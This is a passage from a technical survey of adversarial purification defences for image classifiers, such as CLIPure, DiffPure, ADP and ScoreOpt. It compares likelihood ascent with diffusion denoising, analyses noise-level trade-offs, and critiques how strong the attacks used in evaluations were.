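*CLIPure* applies ascent to a compressed description of the picture instead of its pixels. It builds on CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures with captions. CLIP turns pictures and captions, such as "a photo of a dog", into lists of numbers called embeddings. It chooses the label whose caption embedding points in the direction most similar to the picture's. The purifier changes the picture's embedding before this comparison but leaves the picture itself unchanged, so strictly speaking this isn't input purification.

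The method has two variants. One estimates the likelihood of an embedding with a diffusion model from the image generator DALL·E 2. The other uses no generative model and replaces the log-likelihood with the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two directions agree) between the embedding of the unfinished caption "a photo of a" and that of the picture. Both variants ignore the embedding's length, as CLIP does when it compares directions. When length was not ignored, the researchers struggled to exceed 10% robust accuracy on ImageNet.

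The table compares both variants to ascent on pixels, which used a different classifier. Each accuracy cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | Running time relative to CLIP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent on pixels | 87.9% / 71.7% | 69.7% / 18.7% | 694 times |
| Ascent on embeddings, diffusion model | 95.2% / 88.0% | 73.1% / 65.0% | 28 times |
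| Ascent on embeddings, cosine similarity | 95.6% / 91.1% | 76.3% / 72.6% | 1.14 times |

The cosine variant has the best results, but its algebra makes them hard to explain. Let u be the picture's embedding and v the embedding of the unfinished caption. The gradient of their cosine similarity is a combination of u and v, so any number of steps produces a vector of the form au + bv. The new score for each label is then a times its old score, plus b times the similarity between that label's caption and v. That similarity is fixed for each label, so the picture affects the second term only through the weight b.

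This operation does not single out the perturbation, so it is hard to see how it could restore the correct label for nine in ten attacked images. The attacker had access to gradients through the whole system, but the attack may still have missed perturbations that would defeat the defence.

### Blur, patches and distortion

Ascent on pixels works best when the attacker adds a small amount to each pixel value. An attacker can also blur a picture, cover part of it or bend it. Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, extend likelihood maximization to these cases by searching for the clean picture and the attacker's settings together. They describe the attacked picture as f(x, ε), where f is the type of alteration and ε stands for its settings, such as the blur pattern or the position and content of a patch. The purifier looks for the x and ε that maximize

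log p(x) + log p(ε) + log p(x_adv | x, ε),

where x_adv is the picture it received. The first term favours natural pictures and comes from a diffusion model. The second favours mild alterations. The third requires that altering x according to ε should reproduce the received picture. The search begins with x equal to the received picture and ε set to no alteration, and then adjusts the two in turn 500 times.

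If the alteration simply adds the perturbation to the picture, and the purifier treats all perturbations as equally likely, the last two terms don't affect the maximization. Any candidate picture can then produce the received one, with the difference between them as the perturbation. That leaves only log p(x) to maximize, which is the method of Chen and colleagues. Plain ascent thus amounts to assuming an additive perturbation of unknown size.

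Nan and colleagues tested this on traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset. The attacker could blur a sign, put a 7-by-7 patch in the middle, displace pixels by up to 1.2 positions, or add up to 24/255 to each pixel value. The table gives robust accuracy.

| Method | Blur | Patch | Distortion | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No purifier | 57.42% | 13.67% | 1.56% | 3.12% |
| Plain ascent | 53.32% | 13.67% | 8.79% | 79.07% |
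| Noise, then denoising | 61.52% | 46.29% | 21.88% | 60.74% |
| Joint search, type of alteration known | 86.91% | 74.22% | 51.37% | 83.20% |
| Joint search over all four types | 76.17% | 57.23% | 37.37% | 66.40% |

Plain ascent did not help against patches and made blurred signs slightly harder to classify. The joint search did far better, but its first version works only if the type of alteration is known, and even the second covers only the four types that its designers included. The designers also chose the weights of the three terms separately for each experiment, using attacked validation pictures. For distorted signs, robust accuracy in their tuning tests ranged from 4% with the worst weights to 57% with the best.

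On CIFAR-10 the joint search had a smaller advantage, scoring 48.24% against distortion to plain ascent's 13.09%. Chen and colleagues had reported 87.50% for plain ascent against another attack that displaces pixels. Their figure was probably higher because that attack moved the pixels less far. Robustness to one kind of distortion is therefore weak evidence of robustness to a stronger version of it.

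### Does ascent undo the attack?

The case for likelihood ascent depends on three claims: that attacked pictures are less likely than clean ones, that ascent brings them back close to the originals, and that it doesn't change their true label.

The evidence that attacked pictures are less likely than clean ones is weak when the model works on pixels. Hill and colleagues found that attacked pictures had only marginally higher energy than clean ones. *CLIPure* reports that a strong diffusion model gave 512 attacked ImageNet pictures almost the same range of likelihoods as the originals. The two groups were much easier to tell apart by their CLIP embeddings, but the attack had targeted CLIP, so it was bound to disturb the embeddings.

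Likelihood can also mislead when the differences are much greater. Grathwohl and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 photographs with pictures of house numbers, using Glow, a generative model trained only on the photographs. Glow gave the photograph the higher likelihood in only 5% of random pairs with one picture of each kind. Their own model did so in 67%.

Ascent needs only a score that points partly back towards the original picture. It doesn't have to tell clean pictures from attacked ones, so these comparisons do not show whether it works. For example, an attack may make a photograph of an empty sky less likely than it was before, but still more likely than a clean photograph of a crowd.

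An attacker could try to prevent this by choosing a perturbation that keeps the likelihood high. Chen and colleagues tested such an attack on their full system, using three weights for the likelihood. Robust accuracy was 77.54%, compared with 75.67% under their standard attack, so the extra requirement did not help the attacker.

A purified picture can be close to the original and still fool the classifier, as the attacked picture did. Limiting how far the purifier can move a picture preserves its content but may also preserve the perturbation. Hill and colleagues argue that part of the perturbation survives inside such a limit, however many steps the purifier takes, so they sample without one. Chen and colleagues accept the limit because unrestricted ascent can change what the picture shows. Sampling without a limit also reduces accuracy on pictures that were never attacked, and Hill and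 colleagues' purifier reduced it by 11 percentage points.

### When the likeliest pictures lie between two classes

Moving an input towards higher likelihood is most likely to change its label where the density is high at the boundary between two classes. *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an example in which each picture is a single number. The two classes follow bell curves with means of −0.5 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. The curves overlap so much that their combined density peaks at 0, where the two classes are equally probable.

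A point at 0.2 more probably belongs to the class on the right, but the score there is −0.15, which points left, towards the boundary. Small ascent steps would bring the point ever closer to 0 without crossing it, and a little noise would then be enough to change its label.

Their remedy, called COUP, adds the classifier's confidence to the quantity that the purifier increases. The direction of each step becomes

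∇log p(x) + λ∇log max p(y|x),

where the maximum is over labels y and λ sets the weight of the classifier. At 0.2, the second gradient is 0.45. With λ = 1 the sum is 0.30, so the point now moves right, towards the middle of its class. By Bayes' rule, this sum is exactly the score of the right-hand class taken alone. In 100,000 simulated runs, Zhang and colleagues found that the added term generally made label changes rarer, provided the classifier was fairly accurate. When they gave the classifier large errors, its guidance became unreliable.

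For real pictures, Zhang and colleagues added the term to the denoising steps of a diffusion model. On 512 CIFAR-10 pictures attacked at 8/255, robust accuracy was 73.05%, compared with 70.64% for the purifier of Nie and colleagues, a gain of about 12 pictures. Clean accuracy rose from 89.02% to 90.04%. Both robust figures are probably too high, because the attack computed gradients by a method that Chen and colleagues found inadequate when they re-tested that purifier. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, adding the term to likelihood maximization raised robust accuracy from 38.67% to 40.55%.

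The one-dimensional example does not show that the classifier's guidance can strengthen a successful attack. After such an attack, the label with the highest confidence is wrong, and the second gradient pushes the picture further towards it. This gradient can help only if the classifier was right at the start or the score corrects its answer early on.

### Raising the classifier's confidence alone

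A purifier that drops p(x) and only increases the classifier's confidence in its current answer has no way to correct a wrong label. If an attack has made the classifier label a cat as a dog with 60% confidence, the purifier changes the picture so that the classifier labels it a dog with 99% confidence.

The "anti-adversary" layer changes the input with two gradient steps that raise the classifier's confidence in its predicted label. Its developers placed it in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier and reported a robust accuracy of 79.2% at 8/255. Croce and colleagues re-tested it with an attack that uses only the final label and makes up to 10,000 queries, and found a robust accuracy of 66.6%, the same as without the layer. Perturbations computed against the classifier alone reduced robust accuracy to 63.7%, both with and without the layer.

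The original figure was so high because many attacks use the classifier's confidence to judge whether a small change has brought them closer to success. With the layer in place, the classifier is almost certain of its answer nearly everywhere, so these attacks get hardly any signal and miss errors that the layer has not removed. The label did change in rare cases, but Croce and colleagues trace these changes to numerical inaccuracies that disappear with smaller steps.

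The "hedge" defence also uses only the classifier, but it does not rely on the predicted label. It takes 20 steps that increase the classifier's loss summed over all the labels. Its developers expected wrong predictions to change more easily than right ones, because misclassified images tend to have stronger gradients. They reported a robust accuracy of 65.7%. Croce and colleagues measured 61.0% with an attack that accounted for the defence and its random starting point, compared with 63.0% for the same classifier without the defence. The defence also made classification 46 times slower. It made almost no difference to the robustness of two other classifiers.

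Moving the input can be very effective when the true label is known. Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) tested this in *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost* by moving CIFAR-10 images in steps that reduce an ordinary classifier's loss for the true label. Robust accuracy rose from 0.18% to 6.18% after one step, 83.64% after three and 96.78% after five. This isn't a usable defence, because it requires the label that the classifier is meant to predict.

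But the true labels of training pictures are available, and a purifier can learn from them. Yeh and colleagues took an existing purifier that learns to turn attacked pictures into clean ones, and trained it to produce clean pictures moved a few steps further towards their true label. The purifier needs no label at test time. With three steps, robust accuracy against an attack that approximates the purifier's gradient rose from 47.37% to 59.94%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.6 points. With seven steps, robust accuracy was only 52.31%. They suggest that the purifier then has to move pictures too far, much as too large a step can overshoot in gradient descent.

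## Adding noise first and then denoising

An ordinary classifier can't label pictures that have only had Gaussian noise added, and likelihood ascent depends on the accuracy of the score it follows. Many purifiers combine the two operations by adding noise to the input and then removing it with a score network, which estimates the score of any picture it receives. None of the experiments below involves backdoor triggers.

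### Training a score network on noisy pictures

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, give two reasons why a score network learns poorly from clean pictures alone. First, real pictures occupy a very small part of the space of possible pixel values, and the score is undefined outside it. On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, their training loss fluctuated irregularly, but it converged once they added almost invisible noise with σ = 0.01. Second, the network sees hardly any examples in regions of low density. In a two-dimensional test with two clusters of points, the network's estimates were reliable only near the cluster centres.

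Denoising score matching solves both problems by training on noisy pictures. The developer takes a training picture x, adds Gaussian noise to get x̃, and adjusts the network s to make

‖x̃ + σ²s(x̃) − x‖²

as small as possible on average. The network therefore learns the correction that leads from the noisy picture back to the clean one. Many clean pictures could have produced the same noisy one, so the best it can do is aim for their average. The correction that does so, divided by σ², is exactly the score of the distribution of noisy pictures. Song and Ermon point out that this is close to the score of clean pictures only when σ is small.

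Yoon and colleagues follow earlier work in training a single network on many noise levels, because strong noise fills the empty regions between images and weak noise preserves detail. They use 232 levels, from σ = 50 down to about 0.008.

This training explains why a purifier might add noise to an input that already contains an unwanted perturbation. A perturbation of 8/255 is about as large as Gaussian noise with σ = 0.03, but an attacker has chosen its pattern, and the network wasn't trained on such patterns. After the purifier adds much stronger Gaussian noise, the input looks more like the training examples, so the network's directions should be more accurate, even if the noise doesn't hide the perturbation.

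### Adaptive Denoising Purification

Yoon and colleagues built their purifier, Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP), on this idea. It works as follows:

1. Add Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 to the input and clip the pixel values to the range from 0 to 1.
2. Compute the score s(x) and choose a step size α.
3. Replace x with x + αs(x), without adding fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the score is almost zero or the number of steps reaches a limit.
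5. Do all of this ten times with different noise, average the classifier's probabilities over the ten results, and return the label with the highest average.

They set σ by a rule of thumb, dividing the median distance between two pictures by √3,072. They left out the noise that Langevin dynamics adds at each step because accuracy improved much faster without it.

The step size depends on how quickly the score changes. ADP makes a tiny trial move, x′ = x + δs(x) with δ = 0.00001, and computes the score there. If the picture is near a peak of the density, the score shrinks as the picture approaches it, and the amount of shrinkage indicates how far there is to go. The formula is

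α = λδ / (1 − s(x)·s(x′)/‖s(x)‖²),

with λ = 0.05. Suppose the trial move shrinks the score by 0.01%. The denominator is then 0.0001 and α is 0.005, which is 500 times the trial move and should shrink the score by 5%. Fourteen such steps would roughly halve it.

To measure the effect of the noise, Yoon and colleagues also tested ADP without it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255 in the attacked rows.

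| Attack | Noise at σ = 0.25 | No noise |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 86.14% | 90.60% |
| Gradients computed as if the purifier left the picture unchanged | 70.01% | 76.87% |
| The same, while also keeping the score small | 70.61% | 80.81% |
| Queries only | 80.80% | 47.6% |

The query-only attacker can't see gradients, so it estimates them by making small random changes to the picture and recording how they affect the system's output, using 1,280 queries per estimate. Adding noise raised robust accuracy by 33 points against this attack but lowered accuracy in every other row.

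The gradient attacks have more information than the query attack, so they should do at least as well. Without noise they did much worse, so their approximation of the gradient must have been poor, and 47.6% is the most informative figure in that column. With noise, the query attack was weaker because random answers hide the small differences it has to measure. The 33-point gain therefore reflects both any real protection and the attacker's difficulty in reading noisy answers.

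Comparing the lowest figure for each version is fairer. With noise, robust accuracy fell to 67.60% when the attacker averaged gradients over 50 draws instead of 15. That is still 20 points above the 47.6% without noise, although later attacks brought ADP far lower. The two versions also differ in how they set the step size, because the adaptive step size worked badly without noise and Yoon and colleagues had to tune the steps by hand.

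On a version of CIFAR-10 with 15 kinds of ordinary damage, such as blur, fog and compression, adding noise lowered ADP's average accuracy from 80.49% to 77.45%, although it raised accuracy on blurred pictures from 73.12% to 75.52%. Yoon and colleagues attribute the lower average to the fact that the corruptions have no size limit, so the noise does not screen them out effectively.

### DiffPure

The purifier of Nie and colleagues, called DiffPure, uses a diffusion model for both operations. The model's noising process runs from time 0, a clean picture, to time 1, pure noise. DiffPure runs it only as far as the diffusion time t*, which takes a single calculation:

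x(t*) = √α x_adv + √(1 − α) ε.

Here x_adv is the attacked picture, ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. For CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255, the paper uses t* = 0.1. With the usual settings for this kind of model, α is then about 0.90, which amounts to adding noise with σ of about 0.17 and shrinking the picture slightly.

The reverse process then goes back to time 0 in steps of h = 0.001, so 100 steps in this case. Each step replaces x with

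x + ½βh(x + 2s(x, t)) + √(βh) z,

where β is the rate of noising at time t, s(x, t) is the score for pictures at that noise level, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The term ½βhx reverses the shrinking. Half of the score term, together with the fresh noise, is exactly a Langevin step for pictures at the current noise level. The other half moves the picture to the next lower level.

Nie and colleagues tested versions of this step with parts removed, using the same diffusion model each time. One variant keeps the initial noise but drops the Langevin part of each reverse step, which makes the denoising deterministic. Another uses only Langevin dynamics with the score for clean images, without first adding noise to the input. The attack was AutoAttack with perturbations of up to 8/255.

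| Method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Langevin dynamics only | 87.36% | 38.54% |
| Noise, then deterministic denoising | 90.79% | 39.86% |
| Noise, then random denoising (DiffPure) | 89.02% | 70.64% |

Adding noise at the start was therefore not enough. Nie and colleagues suspect that the Langevin variant did badly because the score for clean pictures is unreliable on perturbed ones. They think the deterministic variant was weak because it lacks randomness, which makes it easier to attack. If so, part of DiffPure's advantage came from making the attacker's task harder. Later attacks reduced the 70.64% considerably.

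When the attacker computed perturbations against the classifier alone, robust accuracy after purification was 89.58%, about the same as clean accuracy.

### How much of the difference remains

Nie and colleagues justify DiffPure with their theorem that the KL divergence between clean and attacked pictures shrinks as the noise grows. Let p_t be the distribution of clean pictures after noising to time t, and q_t the same for attacked pictures. The proof gives the rate at which the divergence between them changes as

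−½β × (the average squared difference between the scores of p_t and q_t),

which is never positive, and is zero only if the two distributions are identical. *LoRID* (2024) proves a version for separate steps. In each step the divergence falls by the amount to which clean and attacked pictures would differ in how one should undo that step.

For any chosen limit, some t* therefore brings the divergence below it. The theorem doesn't give the divergence at t* = 0.1. For a single picture and a perturbation that moves every value by 8/255, the formula ‖δ‖²/2σ² with σ = 0.17 gives about 52 nats. An observer who knew the picture and the perturbation could tell whether a noised copy had been perturbed, with about one error in six million copies. The divergence between the full distributions p_t and q_t can't exceed the average over such pairs, but it could be much smaller. Calculating it would require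 knowing the distribution of all natural pictures.

*Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which describes a similar purifier, acknowledges that part of the perturbation may survive when the diffusion time is short. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification from Random Noise* (2022) argues that the noised picture still carries corrupted structures that can trap the reverse process. Its purifier therefore starts from pure noise and uses the attacked picture only as a guide. The strength of the guidance is then hard to choose, because guidance strong enough to restore the content can also restore the perturbation.

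Even a divergence of zero would not guarantee correct labels, because the theorem compares whole distributions of pictures and a classifier has to label each picture. Suppose cats and dogs were equally common, and an attacker could turn every cat picture into a natural picture of a dog and every dog picture into one of a cat. The clean and attacked distributions could then be identical, even though every label would be wrong.

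*ADBM* (2024) offers a stronger guarantee by training a different diffusion model, whose reverse process starts from noised attacked pictures and leads to the clean originals. If the training loss reached zero, a single denoising step would remove the perturbation completely, and *ADBM* argues that no comparably strong result holds for DiffPure. In practice, the loss doesn't reach zero. The model must also be trained on attacked pictures, so it loses some of the independence from particular attacks that made purification attractive.

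### Drawing a sample instead of climbing to a peak

Likelihood ascent looks for a likely picture near the input. The reverse process draws a random one. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *DensePure*, work out which pictures it tends to draw. If an ideal reverse process starts directly from the attacked picture, treating it as if it were a noisy one, the probability density of ending at a picture x is proportional to

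p(x) exp(−‖x − x_adv‖² / 2σ²),

where σ is the noise level at the starting time. A picture is a likely result if it is both natural and close to the input. The factor p(x) also means that an ideal process can't end at a picture with zero density, such as one with visible speckle that never occurs in the training data.

Take two candidates, the original x₀ and a picture x₁ from another class. The original is the more probable result if

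‖x_adv − x₀‖² − ‖x_adv − x₁‖² < 2σ² log(p(x₀)/p(x₁)).

If the two pictures are equally likely, the right-hand side is zero and the closer one is preferred. If x₁ is more typical, it can be preferred even when it is further away. This effect grows with σ, so strong noise favours typical pictures over faithful ones.

Xiao and colleagues show that the inputs for which the densest denoised result has the correct label form a union of regions, one around each picture of the right class. This union can be much larger than the region around the original picture alone. Since any single draw may give the wrong label, they run the reverse process many times and take a majority vote. Combined with randomized smoothing, this method raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by 7% on average over earlier methods and roughly matched them on CIFAR-10.

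Their formula describes a reverse process that starts without added noise, whereas DiffPure adds noise first, so DiffPure's results are more spread out. Zhang and colleagues, who developed COUP, question whether this initial noise is needed. They argue that diffusion models need the noising process for training, and that researchers carried it over from image generation to purification without testing it. In their experiments, DiffPure was more robust without the initial noise. This conflicts with ADP's results against the query attack, but the two purifiers differ. ADP adds randomness only at the start, so removing its initial noise makes it deterministic, while DiffPure's reverse process still adds noise at every step.

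### A one-dimensional example

The differences are easiest to see when each picture is a single number. Suppose two equally common classes, "+" and "−", follow bell curves centred at 1 and −1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The classifier returns "+" for any number above zero. An input from the "+" class starts at 0.2, and an attacker pushes it to −0.1.

The score at a point x is (tanh(4x) − x)/0.25. At the clean input, 0.2, the score is about 1.9, so ascent moves the input right, to the peak near 1. At the attacked input, −0.1, it is about −1.1, so ascent moves the input left, to the peak near −1, and the classification stays wrong.

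Adding noise with σ = 0.5 before ascent moves the attacked input above zero in the 42% of runs where the noise exceeds 0.1, and ascent then takes it to the right class. The clean input stays above zero in only 66% of runs. Deterministic or one-step denoising gives the same result because, by symmetry, neither can move a point across zero. Random reverse steps can move points across zero, which brings both figures slightly closer to 50%.

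| Method | Clean input at 0.2 | Attacked input at −0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascent only | 100% | 0% |
| Noise, then ascent | 66% | 42% |
| Noise, then random denoising | 62% | 44% |
| Random denoising without initial noise | 70% | 40% |

Each figure is the share of runs that end on the "+" side. *NADD* (2026) illustrates diffusion purification with a similar two-peaked distribution and uses the term "purification error" for a run that ends in the wrong class.

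A majority vote over many runs still gets the attacked input wrong with every method. Noise makes the error probable instead of certain, but it also lowers the chance of classifying the clean input correctly by 30 points or more. The KL divergence between the two noisy inputs is 0.3²/(2 × 0.5²), or 0.18 nats, compared with 52 in the CIFAR-10 case. Even this small divergence can reverse the vote when the input starts near the boundary.

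In this example, the attacker has pushed the input further than usual, past the true midpoint between the classes, where even an ideal classifier would give "+" a probability of only 31%. Real perturbations are small compared with the distances between pictures. The rule that Yoon and colleagues used to set σ implies a median distance of about 14 between two CIFAR-10 pictures, while a perturbation of 8/255 has a length of at most 1.74. An exact model of natural pictures should therefore return most attacked pictures to the right class. Real purifiers use a learned approximation, and an adaptive attacker can search for inputs where it is wrong.

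### Optimization with noise in every step

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Score-Based Optimization* (Zhang, Luo and Zhang, 2023) describes ScoreOpt, which combines features of likelihood ascent and reverse diffusion. It optimizes a single image, as ascent does, instead of drawing a sample. It uses scores at several noise levels, as diffusion purifiers do, but picks a level at random at each step instead of working down from t* to zero.

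The aim is to find the clean picture x that is most probable given the attacked picture x_adv, which means maximizing log p(x) + log p(x_adv|x). A diffusion model supplies the first term. The second term should keep x faithful to the input, but nobody knows its exact form, so Zhang, Luo and Zhang compared three choices. In each, D is the denoiser's one-step estimate of the clean picture.

- Without a second term, the purifier only reduces ‖D(x + σε) − x‖², the error in denoising x. With many steps, the picture gradually lost its content, and both clean and robust accuracy fell sharply.
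- With a penalty on ‖x − x_adv‖², clean accuracy stayed high but robust accuracy dropped, because staying close to the attacked pixels preserves the perturbation. The result also depended heavily on the weight of the penalty.
- With a penalty on the difference between D(x + σε₁) and D(x_adv + σε₂), both accuracies levelled off as the number of steps grew, and robust accuracy stayed near its best value.

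The last option adds noise to both pictures and denoises them before comparing them. It preserves what survives both steps and lets the purifier change the rest, which ideally includes the perturbation.

The algorithm has two versions. One updates the picture itself, so the final result contains no added noise. The other adds noise to the picture, optimizes the noisy picture for a few steps, and then denoises it in a single step. On CIFAR-10, the first version had a clean accuracy of 90.78% and a robust accuracy of 82.85%, while the second had a clean accuracy of 93.44% and a robust accuracy of 90.59%. Robust accuracy was measured against an attack that treated the purifier as leaving the picture unchanged.

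Robust accuracy within three points of clean accuracy suggests that the attack was weak, and a stronger attack reduced robust accuracy to 67.68%. The stronger attack approximated the full purifier with one-step denoising when computing gradients. This approximation was as effective as exact gradients when the purifier took a single step, but Zhang, Luo and Zhang did not report the same check for the several steps that the method normally takes.

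### Running time

How much compute all these purifiers need depends mainly on how often they run the score network. ADP runs it twice per step for each of ten noisy copies, once for the step itself and once for the trial move. That makes 20 evaluations per step, although the ten copies can run in parallel.

On a V100 graphics card, Nie and colleagues measured 10.56 seconds per CIFAR-10 image for DiffPure at t* = 0.1, compared with 0.055 seconds for the classifier alone. DiffPure's running time grows in proportion to t*. They conclude that the method is too slow for real-time use.

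Each ScoreOpt step takes about twice as long as an ordinary denoising step, but ScoreOpt needs far fewer steps. Zhang, Luo and Zhang measured 0.36 seconds per picture for five optimization steps and 3.34 seconds for 100 denoising steps.

Long reverse processes may not be worth the extra computation. When the same researchers tested diffusion purification on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy was 40.03% with one denoising step, 48.83% with 20 and 47.85% with 80. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (2024) trains a model to do the whole purification in one step.

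## How much noise to add: the trade-off with clean accuracy

A purifier that adds noise and then denoises works only within a limited range of noise levels. With too little noise, the perturbation still fools the classifier after denoising. With too much, the denoiser has too little of the picture left to work from and may produce a plausible image of something else. Nie and colleagues argue that a workable range exists because a perturbation consists of small local patterns, whereas an image's class depends on its overall structure, which survives more noise. The results below concern adversarial perturbations and ordinary image damage, not backdoor triggers.

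### Converting diffusion time to a noise level

Studies of diffusion purifiers report the diffusion time t*, while Yoon and colleagues report σ. The conversion between them depends on how quickly the diffusion model adds noise. Nie and colleagues use a linear schedule, in which the noising rate β rises steadily with time. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, use the standard values for such a schedule, with the variance added per step growing from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. This corresponds to β rising from 0.1 to 20 between time 0 and time 1.

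Adding up β from 0 to t* gives

B = 0.1t* + 9.95t*².

In DiffPure's noising formula, α equals exp(−B). Dividing the noised picture by √α returns it to its original scale and leaves noise with a standard deviation of √(exp(B) − 1). Diffusion models usually represent pixel values as numbers from −1 to 1, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the noise is half as large:

σ = ½√(exp(B) − 1).

At t* = 0.1, B is 0.1095 and σ is about 0.17.

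| t* | σ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0.075 | 0.13 | DiffPure on CIFAR-10, Euclidean limit 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | DiffPure on CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | DiffPure on ImageNet, limit 4/255 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | Most robust setting for a single pass in Lee and Kim's CIFAR-10 tests |
| 0.5 | 1.71 | DiffPure on photographs of faces, limit 16/255 |

ADP's σ of 0.25 is therefore close to DiffPure's setting for ImageNet. But the two purifiers are not equally random, because DiffPure also adds fresh noise during its reverse steps. σ doesn't include this noise, which has the same total strength as the noise added at the start.

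### A bound on the distance from the clean picture

Nie and colleagues prove a limit on how far the purified picture x̂ can be from the clean picture x. With a chosen probability,

‖x̂ − x‖ ≤ ‖δ‖ + C√(exp(2γ) − 1) + γS.

Here δ is the perturbation and γ is half of B. S is twice the maximum length of the estimated score, and C depends on the number of pixel values and the chosen probability. The first term is the size of the perturbation and doesn't depend on t*. The second term comes from the noise and the third from the denoiser's corrections, and both grow with t*.

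The bound is smallest at t* = 0, where the purifier does nothing and the distance is exactly ‖δ‖, so minimizing the bound alone would mean adding no noise. But the KL divergence between clean and attacked pictures provably falls as t* increases, which on its own would favor adding as much noise as possible. Nie and colleagues conclude that the best t* lies in between, but neither result gives its value.

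The bound is also very loose. Since 2γ = B, the square root in the second term equals 2σ, so the term is σC for pixel values between 0 and 1. For a CIFAR-10 picture and a probability of 95%, C is about 81. At t* = 0.1 the second term is 13.8, which is about the median distance between two CIFAR-10 pictures, so the bound could hold even if the purifier had replaced the picture with a different one.

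The bound is loose because the proof adds the size of the noise to the size of the denoiser's corrections. In practice the corrections largely cancel the noise, since the denoiser is meant to remove it. A useful noise level therefore has to be found by experiment.

### Accuracy at different noise levels

Yoon and colleagues tested ADP on CIFAR-10 at eight noise levels, using two attacks with perturbations of up to 8/255. The first attack ignores the purifier. The second computes gradients as if the purifier left the image unchanged, and averages them over 15 draws of noise. Without a purifier, the classifier had a clean accuracy of 95.80% and a robust accuracy of 0%.

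| σ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, purifier ignored | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.35% | 66.94% | 6.08% |
| 0.10 | 93.09% | 87.13% | 41.06% |
| 0.15 | 90.36% | 86.34% | 57.73% |
| 0.20 | 86.80% | 85.74% | 67.36% |
| 0.25 | 86.14% | 83.93% | 70.01% |
| 0.30 | 80.98% | 78.89% | 69.06% |
| 0.35 | 79.44% | 77.54% | 69.70% |
| 0.40 | 77.41% | 75.80% | 69.67% |

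The paper's main comparison gives somewhat lower figures for the attack that ignores the purifier, 85.45% at σ = 0.10 and 80.24% at σ = 0.25. Differences of two or three points in that column therefore mean little.

The best noise level depends on what the attacker knows. A developer who tested only the first attack would choose σ = 0.10 and expect 87% robust accuracy. Against the adaptive attack, robust accuracy is 41% at σ = 0.10 and 70% at σ = 0.25, but the higher noise level lowers clean accuracy by seven points.

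Raising σ above 0.25 doesn't improve robust accuracy against the adaptive attack, which stays at about 70% because two effects cancel. The share of correctly classified pictures that withstand the attack, estimated roughly by dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy, rises from 81% at σ = 0.25 to 90% at σ = 0.40. But the purifier also damages more pictures so badly that the classifier gets them wrong without any attack, which lowers clean accuracy by nine points over the same range.

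Nie and colleagues found a similar pattern with DiffPure, where clean accuracy falls steadily as t* grows, while robust accuracy first rises and then falls. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%. The same change raised robust accuracy from 77.43% to 81.40% against an attack that treats the purifier as leaving the image unchanged.

The best t* also depends on the type of perturbation. Nie and colleagues used 0.075 for a Euclidean limit of 0.5, 0.1 for a limit of 8/255, and 0.15 for an attack that slightly displaces pixels. (Their discussion of these results swaps the first two values, but their main results and their remark that the Euclidean attack changes pictures least both support this order.) A defender who doesn't know which attack to expect has to compromise. With t* = 0.125 for all three attacks, DiffPure's clean accuracy was 88.2%.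 Its robust accuracy was 70.0% at 8/255, 70.9% at a Euclidean limit of 1 (twice the usual limit), and 55.0% against displaced pixels.

### Stronger attacks favour more noise

Lee and Kim used an attack that follows gradients through the denoising steps, with 200 updates per image and 20 noise draws per update. On CIFAR-10, they varied the diffusion time t* from 0.03 to 0.3 and always used five denoising steps. Robust accuracy under this attack peaked at t* = 0.2, or σ = 0.36, which is about twice the σ = 0.17 that Nie and colleagues had chosen using weaker attacks.

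They also found that random denoising was more robust than deterministic denoising at low noise levels, but beyond t* = 0.2 deterministic denoising gave better clean and robust accuracy. This fits the fact that random denoising adds noise of its own, which helps when the initial noise is weak but does further damage when the initial noise is strong.

In *DiffAttack*, Kang, Song and Li (2023) ran a similar test on ImageNet with their own, stronger attack and perturbations of up to 4/255. The last column is again robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy.

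| t* | σ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.09 | 71.88% | 12.46% | 17% |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 68.75% | 24.62% | 36% |
| 0.15 | 0.26 | 67.79% | 28.13% | 41% |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 65.62% | 26.83% | 41% |

Robust accuracy more than doubled as t* increased from 0.05 to 0.15, while clean accuracy fell by only four points. Beyond 0.15, the ratio of robust to clean accuracy stopped rising, and further loss of clean accuracy lowered robust accuracy too.

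Kang and colleagues attribute the poor results at short diffusion times partly to the attacker being able to compute useful gradients more easily when the purification process is short. If so, some of the gain from a longer diffusion time comes from hampering the attack rather than from removing more of the perturbation. The best noise level against today's attacks could then shift again if attackers find better gradients.

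Noise can also reduce robust accuracy if the classifier is already robust. Lee and Kim put a diffusion purifier in front of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier. The classifier's robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 8/255 was 69.03% without the purifier, 58.24% with it at t* = 0.1, and 52.97% at t* = 0.2. Nie and colleagues had found that the same kind of combination improved robustness, but they used a weaker attack.

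### Larger pictures and coarser features

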